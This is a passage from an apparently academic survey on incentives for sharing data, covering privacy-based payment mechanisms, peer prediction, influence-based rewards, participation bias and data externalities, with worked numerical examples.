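The weakness of swapping data is that the best equilibrium is not the only one. If every hospital labels a single scan, none gains by labelling a second, because nobody has another scan to swap for it. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* therefore has participants report their costs and benefits to a coordinator, who recommends the largest amounts of data that they can sustain collecting. No other outcome would make one participant better off without making another worse off. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the coordinator can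 exclude anyone who collects less than recommended and give no credit for extra data. Without enforcement, a participant could understate how much it was willing to collect, so that the others collected more, and then collect extra data itself to swap for theirs.

Competitors have a further reason to hold back data, since sharing it also improves their rivals' products. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) shows that firms in the same market can always find a partial exchange that benefits all of them. It also proposes an exchange that protects their market shares and gives them no reason to misreport how much data they have, but it assumes that their data differ only in quantity and does not consider how sharing affects competition for future customers.

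### A consortium and a million users

These remedies suit organisations better than individuals. The 24 research organisations in ENGAGE, a consortium that Bassily and colleagues cite, pooled genomic data on more than 600,000 people. An average member supplied about 4 per cent of the data, enough for the others to notice if it stopped contributing. Organisations can also sign contracts and check each other's contributions.

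Suppose instead that a million people each hold one record, and the accuracy formula from the hospital example applies. The shared model has an accuracy of 0.998, and one more record raises it by about a billionth. If the burden of sharing is equivalent to losing 0.001 of accuracy, it is a million times the benefit a person gets from her own record. No plausible improvement in the model would change that, so the benefit of the shared model can motivate her to contribute only if she would lose access by refusing.

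Excluding people who refuse can work, but it gives the collector much more power over individuals than over hospitals. A hospital that leaves the consortium still has a net benefit of 0.70. A person with one record can't train a useful model, so a guarantee that she will do no worse than she would alone doesn't protect her. The collector could leave her with almost no net benefit, as can happen in Cummings and colleagues' model.

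Personal benefits largely avoid this problem, because nobody has to weaken the model on purpose to give people a reason to share.

Individuals may also be able to free-ride after they have shared. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) studies services that let users remove their data from a trained model. Each user is tempted to withdraw her data and hope that enough others leave theirs in, especially if she cares little about accuracy. The paper's model therefore includes compensation for leaving data in. With this compensation, users left in roughly 73 to 75 per cent of their data, and those who valued accuracy most left in about as much as those who valued it least.

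## Combining payment with a useful service

A collector whose result is useful to data providers needs to pay them only when the result alone is not enough to persuade them to take part. In the earlier population of 100 people, a collector with nothing else to offer had to pay everyone $0.40 for an ε of 0.1, while a service worth $0.40 made payment unnecessary. If the service is worth only $0.20, the collector can pay each person the remaining $0.20, for a total of $20 instead of $40.

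Fallah and colleagues work out the payments when the service people get in return for their data is the estimate computed from it. A person who shares her data bears the squared error of the pooled estimate plus her privacy cost, minus whatever the platform pays her in money, goods or services. The model treats a squared error of 1 as being as bad as losing $1. If she stays out, she keeps her privacy but has only her own data, which gives a squared error of σ². The platform knows how privacy cost rates vary across the population but not any individual's rate, and it wants to minimize the sum of error and payments.

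### The payment, term by term

Let ε(c) be the privacy loss that the platform assigns on average to someone who reports a rate of c, and MSE the expected error of the pooled estimate. The payment is then

p(c) = MSE − σ² + c·ε(c) + ∫ε(z)dz,

where the integral runs from c up to the highest possible rate.

The formula comes from the requirement that nobody gain by lying about their rate. Someone whose rate is below c by a small amount δ could claim a rate of c. She would get the same estimate, payment and ε as an honest person with that rate, but her loss from reduced privacy would be δ·ε(c) smaller. Telling the truth must therefore leave her at least δ·ε(c) better off than that person. Adding up these advantages from the highest rate down to her own gives the integral, which is her information rent. The platform leaves the person with the highest rate just as well off as if she had stayed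 out, which fixes the level of everybody's payment. The rule also requires that ε(c) never rise with c, because otherwise people would gain by exaggerating their rates.

Suppose an estimate from a person's own data has an error of 0.25, the pooled estimate has an error of 0.02, cost rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ε(c) = 0.1(1 − c). The terms for a provider with a cost rate of 0.5 are as follows.

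| Term | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | The error that remains if she joins | +$0.02 |
| −σ² | The error she escapes by joining | −$0.25 |
| c·ε(c) | Her privacy cost, 0.5 × 0.05 | +$0.025 |
| ∫ε(z)dz | Her information rent | +$0.0125 |
| Total | | −$0.1925 |

If she gained no accuracy, the platform would have to pay her $0.0375 to compensate her for the loss of privacy and give her a reason to report honestly. But the estimate is worth $0.23 to her, so the formula gives a payment of about −$0.19, which means that she pays the platform.

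### Fees and discounts

A negative payment means the person pays the platform. In this example, p(c) simplifies to 0.05(1 − c²) − 0.23, so the platform could charge everyone $0.23 and refund up to $0.05, with the largest refunds going to those who share the most. A person with a rate of 1 shares nothing and pays the full $0.23. Meta's discount for customers who share data has the same structure.

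Fallah and colleagues define payments as amounts of zero or more, but their derivation doesn't impose that limit, and here the formula gives negative payments. If the platform replaced those with zero, everyone would receive the same payment whatever they reported, so everyone would claim a rate of 1 to get an ε of zero, and the platform would have no data. To keep people honest at the same privacy levels, it would have to raise every payment by $0.23, and would then pay exactly as much as a collector that offers no service.

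A platform that can't charge fees does better if it stops asking providers for their cost rates and gives everyone the same ε. In this example, an error of 0.02 corresponds to about 210 providers. If they all accept an ε of 0.2, the error falls to about 0.002. The most reluctant provider then loses $0.20 worth of privacy but gains nearly $0.25 from the better accuracy, so everyone joins without payment.

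### Small groups need money

The amount of money the platform needs depends heavily on how many people take part. The next table uses the same formula, with σ² still 0.25, but gives everyone a known cost rate of 1, so nobody earns an information rent. The platform chooses the ε that is best for it and may charge fees.

| Providers | ε for each | Error of the pooled estimate | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
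| 10 | 0.35 | 0.19 | $0.29 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.09 | $0.005 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.04 | −$0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −$0.23 |

With 10 people, the estimate is only slightly better than what each could produce alone, and each has to give up a lot of privacy. Payments fall to zero at about 31 people, and beyond that the estimate is worth more than the privacy people give up. A new service might therefore pay its first users and later charge for the same service.

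Fallah and colleagues illustrate their method with two users whose cost rates lie between 1 and 2. By their formula, the error of the pooled estimate is at least about 0.51, twice the error of each user's own estimate. The payments therefore have to compensate users for a worse estimate as well as for their privacy, although in practice a user could ignore the platform's estimate and use her own.

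The platform also buys more accuracy when providers care about it. For a group of n people, it minimises

(n + 1)·MSE + Σφ_i·ε_i,

where φ_i is provider i's virtual cost, her own rate plus the extra rent that buying from her creates for cheaper people. The error counts n + 1 times because a more accurate estimate benefits the platform directly and also lowers the payment it owes each of the n providers. With 100 people and a known rate of 1, the best total privacy loss is about 7.4, compared with 1.6 if only the platform valued accuracy, and the variance of the noise falls from 0.79 to 0.04.

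This platform pays some people, unlike Cummings and colleagues' platform, which pays nobody. Someone with a higher virtual cost gets a smaller ε, and above some cutoff the platform doesn't use her data at all.

These results assume that the platform knows how much each person values accuracy, though that value can differ between people. Fallah and colleagues leave aside the harder case in which people can misstate that value too. A patient who badly wants a treatment has reason to understate her interest if the platform will charge for it. The model also assumes that people's cost rates are unrelated to their data. Fallah and colleagues think this is reasonable for Hu-manity.co, a company that pays people for medical data, if people decide how much they value privacy before they learn their results. They doubt that it holds for financial records, where the sample could be biased.

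### Who adds the noise

The discussion so far has assumed central privacy, in which providers have to trust the platform to add the noise. Under local privacy, each provider adds her own noise, and the platform weights her data in proportion to 1/(σ² + 2/ε_i²), so data with less added noise gets more weight.

The platform does at least as well under central privacy as under local privacy. In a local plan with weights w_i and privacy losses ε_i, provider i's noise adds 2(w_i/ε_i)² to the variance of the estimate. A central platform can use the same weights and protect everyone just as well with one draw of noise, just large enough for the provider with the highest w_i/ε_i. The variance of that noise is the largest of the individual amounts instead of their sum. With 100 equal providers, the noise variance is a hundredth as large for the same privacy. The two forms are equally good only when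 the platform relies on a single provider.

The choice between central and local privacy also changes whose data the platform buys. Under local privacy, the information in a person's noisy answer is roughly proportional to ε² when ε is small, while her privacy cost is proportional to ε, so buying a little privacy from many people is wasteful. For 100 people with a known cost rate of 1, the central optimum is to take an ε of 0.07 from each, which gives an error of 0.04. The optimum under the local formula is to take an ε of about 2.9 from four people and nothing from the other 96, which gives an error of 0.12. The four would receive about $2.80 each, and the others would pay about $0.13 each for the estimate.

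Wang and colleagues' collector also does best by recruiting a few people at a moderately high ε. As in their setting, the linear cost formula is unreliable at this level, and Fallah and colleagues' proof that their local estimator is near-optimal covers only ε up to 1.

Some people get more privacy under the local form. Fallah and colleagues consider a large group in which one person has a slightly higher virtual cost than everyone else. The local platform may drop her while the central platform keeps using her data. Under central privacy, dropping her would shift her weight to the others, which would raise their ε and the compensation they need. Under local privacy, each person's ε depends only on the noise that person adds, so the platform can shift the weight without paying anyone more.

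To find the central optimum, the platform sorts people by virtual cost, works out the best total for every possible cutoff, and keeps the best one. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of people. The local problem can have several solutions that are each better than any similar one, so a method that improves step by step may stop at one that isn't the best overall. Fallah and colleagues instead search a fine grid, which gets within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost in a reasonable time. Under either form, the platform must also calculate the information rent, which depends on the ε it would have given each person at every higher cost rate. An approximation leaves people a small incentive to lie, which the platform can make as small as it likes.

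### Paying devices in accuracy and money

*REALFM* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) rewards devices in federated learning with both payment and a model. It extends accuracy shaping, in which devices that contribute more get a better model. The server decides in advance what share of the model's value to keep, and after training it divides the rest among the devices at a fixed rate per data point.

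A device receives money, like extra accuracy, only once it uses more data than it would have used alone. It then earns r for each additional data point, so the improvement in the model only has to cover the remaining cost, c − r.

In the earlier example of 100 hospitals, where labelling a scan costs 0.001, accuracy shaping alone leads each hospital to label about 288 scans. If the server also pays 0.0004 for every scan beyond the first 100, each hospital labels about 417. But accuracy rises only from 0.988 to 0.990, which is worth 0.2 to the 100 hospitals together, while the server pays them 12.7 in total. The payment gains little because the model is already nearly perfect. It would make more sense if the server valued such a small gain in accuracy far more than the hospitals do.

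Bornstein and colleagues make that assumption about devices as well as the server. They value a model with accuracy a at 1/(1 − a)² − 1, so improving accuracy from 48 to 49 per cent raises the model's value from 2.7 to 2.8, while improving it from 98 to 99 per cent raises the value from about 2,500 to 10,000. This formula may suit companies that compete to have the best model, but it has a large effect on the paper's results.

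Experiments tested RealFM with 8 and 16 devices on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). With 16 devices, shared training beat local training by nearly 20 per cent on CIFAR-10, and raised accuracy on MNIST from about 98 per cent to over 99. The devices' calculated data contributions were over 250 per cent higher on CIFAR-10 than the amount they would use alone, and nearly 700 per cent higher on MNIST. The server's benefit under RealFM was over 15 times as large on CIFAR-10, and over a thousand times as large on MNIST, as under a federated version of Karimireddy and colleagues' mechanism.

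The large gain on MNIST comes mainly from the value assumed for near-perfect accuracy. Bornstein and colleagues trained the models, then used their formula to calculate how much extra data the improvement in accuracy should draw out, so no device actually decided how much to contribute. In a later version of the experiments, which reports gains of up to five orders of magnitude, the server keeps all of the model's value (r = 0), so these experiments don't measure what payment adds.

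### When people who stay out get the result too

An appendix to Fallah and colleagues' paper covers the case in which people who refuse to join still see the pooled estimate. Someone who refuses then gets the estimate made from everyone else's data, so the error of that estimate replaces σ² in the payment formula. Joining is worth only the improvement that one more person's data make to the estimate.

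In the example with about 210 providers, that improvement is roughly 0.0002. If the platform could exclude people who refuse, the provider with a rate of 0.5 would pay it $0.19, and it would collect about $41 from all 210 providers. If it couldn't, it would pay that provider $0.037, almost as much as a collector with no service would pay, and would pay out about $7 in total.

The best privacy levels stay the same in both cases, because what a person gets by staying out doesn't depend on the cost rate she reports. Publishing the result changes who pays for it but not how much data the platform should use. A public hospital that must publish its findings therefore needs a budget for data, even if its patients value those findings highly.

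Exclusion is harder in federated learning, because devices normally receive the current model in every round of training. RealFM relies on devices to report their costs honestly and, when training ends, to keep only the model they have earned. *FACT or Fiction* proposes a mechanism that penalises free-riding and makes participants compete, so that they have no reason to give the server false information. This doesn't stop devices from keeping the copies they received during training. Bornstein and colleagues suggest training smaller versions of the model on devices that contribute less, so that those devices never receive the full model.

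## Who takes part, and whether their data are true

Under FairQuery, people report a cost rate, which measures how much they mind losing privacy, and this rate can be as sensitive as their data. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have an illness they would rather hide. Fifteen of the 20 state a rate of 4, as do 20 of the 80 healthy patients. A collector who knows these proportions can infer, without opening a patient's record, that a patient who states a rate of 4 has a 15 in 35 chance of being ill, or 43 per cent. FairQuery pays her for the use of her record but not for what her stated rate reveals.

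### Why an auction cannot pay for both

Ghosh and Roth prove that if cost rates can be arbitrarily high, no mechanism in which people report their rates can compensate them for both losses and still give a useful estimate. An estimate counts as useful if its error is less than half the population at least two times in three, which is a low standard.

1. The result has to depend on people's answers. On the real data, there is at least one half of the possible range, say the upper half, where the estimate falls no more than half the time. If everyone had answered yes, it would have to fall there at least two-thirds of the time. Changing everybody's answer can raise a probability by a factor of at most e^(Σε_i), so the privacy losses must add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29.
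2. The participation constraint then puts the total payment at 0.29 times the lowest cost rate or more. If everybody has a rate of $1 million, the collector pays at least $288,000.
3. Cost rates now count as private data, so the privacy guarantee covers them as well. The collector sees the total bill, which makes the bill part of the output. One person's data can multiply the probability of an output only by a limited factor, and zero times any factor is still zero. A bill below $288,000 cannot occur when everybody's rate is $1 million, so it cannot occur when everybody's rate is $1 either.
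4. The same argument works for a rate of $1 billion or any higher figure, so no finite payment is enough.

Step 3 no longer holds if the definition of privacy is loosened slightly to allow a tiny chance of failure, or if the payments are hidden. But *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) shows that neither change helps if the mechanism also has to be truthful.

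Their proof starts with 100 people who all answer no and don't care about privacy at all. They change one person's answer to yes and give her an enormous cost rate. The collector cannot pay her more than it would if her rate were zero, because otherwise people with a rate of zero would claim a high one. With her payment capped, she will take part only if the published result hardly depends on her. They then set her rate back to zero, leave her answer as yes, and repeat both steps with the next person. After 200 changes everybody answers yes. Each change shifts the probability of any result by less than 1/600, so together they shift it by less than a third, which is too little to tell a population that all answers yes from one that all answers no.

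How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly people react to tiny risks. The theorem assumes that, for any given payment, a person with a high enough rate would refuse it over a change in probability of 1/(6n), or one in 600,000 for 100,000 patients. Nissim and colleagues point out that if people ignored changes of roughly 1/n, the collector could pay everybody the same sum and use the answers of a few people chosen at random. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers everybody, however sensitive, but it does not imply that ordinary surveys will fail.

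### Ways round the result

The collector could refuse to consider rates above some limit, but Ghosh and Roth reject this because people with higher rates would not take part. That would bring back the bias the auction was supposed to remove.

Nissim and colleagues instead assume that only a yes is sensitive, and that people who would answer yes have higher cost rates. Their mechanism offers everyone an equal share of the budget and counts anyone whose rate is too high for that payment as a no. An ill patient with such a rate then affects the result in the same way as a healthy one, so she loses no privacy and needs no payment.

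The estimate can be badly wrong if many people are reluctant. In the earlier population of 100, 15 of the 50 low-cost people and 35 of the 50 high-cost people would answer yes. With a budget of $40 and an ε of 0.1, the mechanism accepts only people with rates up to 2 and counts all 50 high-cost people as no. Its estimates therefore centre on 15, when the true count is 50. Including everyone would take a budget of $80, which is twice the highest privacy cost in the group for each person. Nissim and colleagues also prove that under this assumption no truthful mechanism with finite payments can be accurate for every possible set of cost rates.

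If the collector knows how costs vary with the answer, it can do better. Fleischer and Lyu (2012), in *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, use the example of a database of which cars have been damaged. Owners of damaged cars lose more from disclosure because their cars would sell for less. Fleischer and Lyu offer everyone the same contract, in which the payment depends on what the record shows, and set the payments so that both kinds of owner accept equally often.

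Suppose cost rates are spread evenly from 0 to 2 for healthy patients and from 0 to 6 for ill ones, and ε is 0.1. A contract that pays $0.16 if the record shows good health and $0.48 if it shows the illness attracts 80 per cent of each group. Whether a patient accepts therefore reveals nothing about their health, and the collector can estimate how many patients are ill by dividing the number of ill patients who accept by 0.8.

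This only works if the collector has the distributions right. If the rates of ill patients really went as high as 8, only 60 per cent of them would accept, and the estimate would be a quarter too low. Another problem is that anyone who sees a payment of $0.48 knows that the patient is ill. Fleischer and Lyu hide the illness by adding noise to each payment. In this example the noise has a scale of $3.20, so many patients would owe the collector money, even though the contract is fair on average.

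In *Take it or Leave it*, Ligett and Roth (2012) do not assume any knowledge of people's privacy costs. They point out that in the usual model, a survey's ε covers a person's decision to take part as well as her answer. If her cost depends only on ε, it is the same whether she joins or refuses, so she should accept any payment, even a cent. People don't behave this way, so Ligett and Roth assume that those who refuse lose only the privacy that their refusal itself gives away.

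In one method, a surveyor stands on a street corner and offers a group of passers-by a fixed price for their data. If too few accept, the surveyor tries a new group at a price a few per cent higher, and continues until nearly everyone in a group accepts. The estimate comes from the last group's answers. The total cost is close to what the surveyor would pay by offering a single price while knowing the least each person would accept.

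Ligett and Roth avoid the impossibility result by weakening the participation constraint. A person can refuse the offer but cannot avoid being asked, and if refusing suggests that she has something to hide, she ends up worse off than if she had not been asked. They call the procedure the "Harassment Mechanism". An estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth requires 10,000 people in the first round alone, although Ligett and Roth did not try to reduce that number.

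The intermediary proposed by Aperjis and Huberman asks people to choose between two payment plans, without asking the least they would accept for their data, and pays enough that almost nobody opts out. In one of their examples, where everyone dislikes risk equally, the average price for small samples falls to about $5.50 per record, compared with $10 for a flat offer and $5 if the intermediary knew the least each person would accept. However, a patient who turns down the plan with the smaller, certain payment still reveals to the intermediary that she probably minds sharing. Only the intermediary learns this, but the scheme does not compensate her for revealing it.

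### Volunteers are not typical either

A collector that offers only a service doesn't learn people's asking prices, so it avoids this disclosure. But some people still stay away, and it can't raise its offer to bring them in. UK Biobank, a health study that relies on unpaid volunteers, invited about 9.2 million people in Britain, and 5.5 per cent of them joined. In 2017, Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues found that the volunteers were healthier than the general population. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was about half that of the general population.

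Volunteers this healthy can still help researchers study how a risk factor relates to a disease, but they give a poor estimate of how common the disease is. A larger sample does not reduce this bias, so even half a million volunteers can give a precise but inaccurate estimate.

Collectors rarely know how the people who stayed away would have answered. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) were able to find out for a Norwegian survey about work during the COVID-19 pandemic. The survey offered people randomly assigned payments for taking part, and the researchers linked it to administrative records that covered both participants and non-participants. They found large differences in labour market outcomes between the two groups, and the resulting bias was still large after they corrected for it in the usual way.

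Random payments also help researchers who have no such records. Suppose 40 per cent of the people approached for a survey answer without payment, and 5 per cent of those who answer are unemployed. With a payment, 50 per cent answer, and 6 per cent of them are unemployed. Because the payment was offered at random, the two groups were alike to begin with. For every 100 people approached, the payment therefore added ten respondents, one of them unemployed. That is an unemployment rate of 10 per cent among people who answer only if paid, twice the rate among those who answer without payment. The rate might be higher still among those who refuse even with payment.

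To extend this pattern to people who never answer, researchers need a model of why they don't. Dutz and colleagues' model allows for two separate unobserved reasons, because a person who declines an invitation may differ from one who never saw it. Its estimates were closer to the records than those of the other methods they tried.

A collector can use small random payments to find out how biased its sample is, which costs much less than removing the bias with high prices and Horvitz–Thompson weighting. Even a collector that relies on its service to attract people could make these payments as a check.

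### Paying for reports that agree

Most of the auctions described so far assume that data are verifiable. When data can't be verified, a flat fee pays as much for invented data as for real data, and a fee per record pays people more the more they invent. A collector with nothing to check the data against can compare providers' reports with each other. *Peer prediction*, a family of payment rules, does this by paying each provider according to how well their report fits other people's.

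Suppose a collector thinks a drug's side effect is equally likely to be common or rare, and asks two clinics which it is. A clinic that examines its patients gets the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and the examination costs it $10. If both clinics examine their patients and report honestly, their answers match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² for both being right plus 0.2² for both being wrong). The collector pays each clinic $56 if their answers match and nothing otherwise.

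| What a clinic does | Chance of a match | Average payment | Payment minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines patients and reports honestly | 68% | $38.08 | $28.08 |
| Makes up an answer | 50% | $28.00 | $28.00 |
| Examines patients and reports the opposite | 32% | $17.92 | $7.92 |
| Agrees on an answer with the other clinic | 100% | $56.00 | $56.00 |

In the first three rows the other clinic is honest, and honesty earns slightly more than the alternatives. The rule is expensive, like Wang and colleagues' payments for agreeing with the majority. An examination that costs $10 earns the clinic $38.

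Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, extend the idea from single answers to whole datasets. They base each payment on how much a provider's dataset and the others' reveal about one another, their *mutual information*. For two datasets D₁ and D₂ and an unknown quantity θ, the basic measure is

Σ p(θ|D₁)·p(θ|D₂)/p(θ), summed over the possible values of θ.

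It equals 1 if one of the datasets gives no information about θ, and is higher if both point to the same value. For the two clinics it is 1.36 when their data agree and 0.64 when they don't. Altering a dataset without seeing the other providers' data cannot make it more informative about those data, so a provider who expects the others to be honest cannot gain on average by lying. With some kinds of data, any lie that would change the collector's conclusion about θ also strictly lowers the payment.

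The collector and the providers must agree on a statistical model in advance, and the datasets must be related only through the model's parameter θ. If two clinics sent samples to the same faulty laboratory, the shared errors would make their data match more closely and raise their payments. The collector must also be able to verify providers' identities, because otherwise one provider could submit the same invented dataset under two names.

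The last row of the table shows the main weakness, which is that both clinics can agree to say "common", save the cost of the examination and always match. Honesty is an equilibrium under these rules, but not the only one, and another may pay more. Collecting data on many days helps a little, because a clinic that says "common" every day gives no information about the other's answers, so the mutual information is zero. But the clinics could still agree on a new invented answer each morning.

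This can matter even when people do not conspire. Akbay, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Impact of Social Learning on Privacy-Preserving Data Collection*, model people who learn roughly what their friends think before they report, as film-goers do. If enough of a person's friends agree, her best strategy is to report their opinion instead of her own. Suppose each person's opinion is right 80 per cent of the time, and she disliked a film that two friends liked. The film is then 80 per cent likely to be good, so she is more likely to match other people if she praises it.

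Akbay and colleagues regard this as good for both sides. She reveals nothing about her own opinion, so she needs no compensation for lost privacy, and her report still helps the collector to judge the film. That is true if the collector wants to know whether the film is good, but a streaming service that wants to recommend films to her would learn only about her friends' tastes.

### A marketplace where two sellers check each other

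Someone also has to pay for peer prediction. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) describes a market in which buyers who want to know an average cover the whole cost. A broker knows what each contributor pays to collect a sample. Having the cheapest contributor collect every sample would minimize the cost, but that contributor could then make them all up. The broker therefore asks the second-cheapest contributor to collect one sample and the cheapest to collect the rest.

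Each of the two receives the cost of the samples, a share of the market's surplus, and an adjustment that depends on how far apart their averages are:

d_i·(σ²/N₁ + σ²/N₂) − d_i·(μ̂₁ − μ̂₂)², with d_i = c_i·N_i²/σ².

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of samples the broker asked for, μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ the reported averages, σ² the variance of one sample and c_i the cost per sample. If both contributors are honest, the two parts cancel out on average. A contributor who has to collect 100 samples at $1 each has a d_i of 10,000 when σ² is 1. If she collects only 25 and invents 75 more with the same average, she saves $75, but her expected deduction rises by $300.

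The check costs the market only the difference between the two contributors' costs of collecting one sample, and Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy prove that no market in which contributors report honestly in equilibrium can do better. They also prove that no rule can make collecting data a contributor's best choice regardless of what the others do, because if nobody else collects any, a contributor can invent data for free and the broker has no real data to compare them with.

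The scheme is also fragile in this example. With a single sample to compare against, the adjustment has a standard deviation of about $14,300, for a job that costs $100, and the contributor may owe the broker money. If two contributors have the same cost, they can collect 50 samples each, which reduces the standard deviation to about $140. A contributor who could already guess the average to within 0.14 standard deviations would do better to invent the data. The model rules this out because it ranks strategies by their worst-case results, as if contributors had no idea of the answer. If the two contributors agreed on an invented average, there would be no deduction, and the larger one would keep an adjustment of $10,100, which the buyers would fund through their prices.

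### Payment by influence on the model

A collector training a model can pay for each data point according to how much it improves the model. Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, define a point's *influence* as the model's error on test data when trained without the point, minus its error when trained with it. Useful points have a positive influence and earn money. If the collector pays for each point as it arrives, the influences add up to the total improvement in the model, so the collector can set its budget in advance.

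If everyone else reports honestly, and a provider has no reason to think her measurement is off in a particular direction, she does best to report honestly too. Richardson and colleagues also consider the case where some people invent their reports. Suppose a model trained only on invented reports would cost the collector $1,000 more in errors than one trained on honest reports, and 70 per cent of 1,000 reports are honest. By their formula, an honest report earns about $0.18 and an invented one loses $0.42, so people who would invent reports do better not to take part.

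But the reward for honesty also shrinks as more people report honestly. If 95 per cent of the reports are honest, one more honest report earns half a cent, because there is little left to correct. The formula leaves out the small benefit of averaging away noise, but that benefit also shrinks quickly as data accumulate. In an experiment with 30 batches of 100 points, influence fell sharply after the first few batches. This encourages people to report early, which is useful to the collector, but gives latecomers little reason to take care over their data.

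All this requires test data that the collector can trust. Chen, Shen and Zheng note that a biased test set rewards people for biasing their reports in the same direction. If the collector has to build its test set from the reports, honest reports earn more than invented ones only if enough of the reports are honest. Half is enough when both kinds are equally noisy, but the collector needs a larger share if the invented reports are more consistent than the honest ones, as made-up data often are. Richardson and colleagues tested their calculations on public data about wine, air quality, crime and Parkinson's disease, and showed that a collector can estimate influence quickly and accurately. However, no one in these tests had to decide whether to lie.

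### Does wanting the service make people honest?

Supporters of the service model can answer that they don't need these mechanisms, because people who want a good result have no reason to spoil it. That is plausible for a personal benefit such as film recommendations. When the benefit is pooled, people may care about the result and still want to change it. Richardson and colleagues mention separate research on people who try to shift a model towards their own data.

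Suppose an office sets its temperature to the average of what ten people say they prefer. Nine say 20 degrees, and the tenth would like 23. If she says 23, the office will be at 20.3 degrees, but if she says 50, it will be at 23. She lies because she cares about the result, and someone who did not care would have no reason to. Using the median instead of the average would remove her reason to lie, since nothing she said could move it from 20.

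Differential privacy also limits lying for gain because, as Ligett and Roth note, nobody can gain much by lying when no single answer can change the result much. People may still lie out of embarrassment. To find out how often they do, a collector would have to compare unpaid answers with reliable records, as Dutz and colleagues did with participation.

### Does money drive out goodwill?

The opposite worry is that payment spoils data people would have given honestly for nothing. Richard Titmuss made the best-known version of this argument, about blood, in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He held that payment discourages people who give out of goodwill and attracts people with a reason to hide an illness. If the same were true of data, fewer willing people would take part when a collector offered money, and those who did would be less honest.

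*Incentives and participation in a medical survey*, a randomised trial in Norway, bears on the first claim. Eventually, 66.4 per cent of people offered a lottery scratch card answered the questionnaire, as did 64.7 per cent of those offered entry to a prize draw. The differences between the groups were no larger than chance would produce. The incentives therefore neither drove people away nor attracted them. Telephone reminders did raise participation, bringing in another 15.3 per cent after 39.2 per cent had already answered.

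A scratch card is a small reward, and survey researchers generally find that cash raises response rates, especially when paid in advance. Modest payments therefore probably do not discourage more people than they attract, at least for surveys. This is weak evidence about patients who already feel that they are helping others with the same disease and might resent being offered money for it.

The second claim is more convincing. A free service attracts mainly people who have some use for it, whereas cash also attracts people who have nothing true to report. A collector who pays a flat fee for data it cannot check is therefore likely to get more invented data than one that offers only a service, even if payment does not make honest people dishonest.

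## What one person's data are worth, and what people accept for them

People who want companies to share the value of data with those who supply it usually have the total value in mind. But a company that negotiates with one person at a time considers how much it would lose if that person refused.

The average value of each person's data can be far higher than what a company would lose if one person withdrew. In the earlier case, a million people each contribute one record to a model. If a perfect model would be worth $1 billion, theirs, with an accuracy of 0.998, is worth $998 million, or $998 per person, but the company would lose only about $1 if one of them withdrew. It could pay everyone $1, a total of $1 million, and keep 99.9 per cent of the value. With 100 million people, the average value is about $10 per record, and the last record adds a tenth of a cent.

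These diminishing returns explain why companies offer little, but not why people accept it, since anyone who minds losing her privacy could refuse. Part of the answer may be a *data externality*, meaning that one person's data also reveal something about other people. Refusing to share therefore protects a person's privacy less than it seems to.

### Two people with similar data

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model a platform that wants to predict a number about each user, such as how much they would pay for a flight. Suppose two users, Ann and Ben, have normally distributed numbers with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The *leaked information* about Ann is how much the platform's data reduce the expected squared error of its estimate of her number. Without data the error is 1, so leaked information ranges from 0 to 1.

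In the simplest version, each person's data show their number exactly. If only Ben shares, the platform's best estimate of Ann's number is 0.9 times Ben's, which removes 0.9², or 81 per cent, of the error. Ann's own data can then remove only the remaining 19 per cent. Suppose she would lose $10 if the platform knew everything about her, and proportionally less if it knew less.

| | Ann's loss if she refuses | Ann's loss if she shares | Least she should accept |
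|---|---|---|---|
| Ben refuses | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Ben shares | $8.10 | $10.00 | $1.90 |

The same is true of Ben, so the platform can buy both people's data for $1.90 each. If complete information about a person is worth $2 to the platform, the platform pays $3.80 for data worth $4 and makes a 20-cent profit. Ann and Ben together lose $20 worth of privacy and receive $3.80.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the data are noisy, with noise as variable as the numbers themselves. If Ann's loss from complete disclosure is v, the least she should accept is

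p = v·(1 − L)²/(2 − L),

where L is what the platform already knows about her from other people. If Ben refuses, L is 0 and she needs 0.50v. If he shares, L is 0.405 and she needs only 0.22v. Buying from both people then costs 0.44v, which is less than buying from one. This happens whenever the correlation is above about 0.85.

An exchange can be beneficial even when the price is low. If complete information were worth $12 per person to the platform, sharing would create more value than people lost in privacy, and the externality would only affect who received the gain. In this model, harm arises when the people who care most about privacy resemble others who sell. One of the paper's examples has two groups of ten people, with a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same group. The first group values privacy slightly less than the platform values the information, so all its members sell.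 If the correlation between the groups is 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that the market does more harm than good once the second group values privacy at more than about 2.2 times what the information is worth to the platform. People in the second group sell nothing, so they bear this loss without payment.

The payment in this model can be money or a service. A platform can get Ann's data as easily with a free app worth $1.90 to her as with $1.90 in cash. Her acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the barter is fair, and replacing the app with a payment would not help her as long as she bargains alone. The auctions described earlier share this problem, because they compensate people only for the use of their own records, not for what other people's records reveal about them.

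Competition between platforms does not reliably solve the problem. If Ann moved to a rival service that Ben doesn't use, the price of her data would rise, but both would lose the benefit of being on the same service. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the total benefit can be smaller with two platforms than with one.

### Why the total payment stops growing

In the model of Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, an intermediary buys data about consumers' willingness to pay and sells them to a producer, which uses them to set prices. Let G be the share of the variation in willingness to pay that everyone's data explain, and G₋ᵢ the share that the data of everyone except consumer i explain. The least that consumer i should accept is

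m_i = (3/8)·(G − G₋ᵢ).

She receives compensation only for the difference her own data make to the price she pays.

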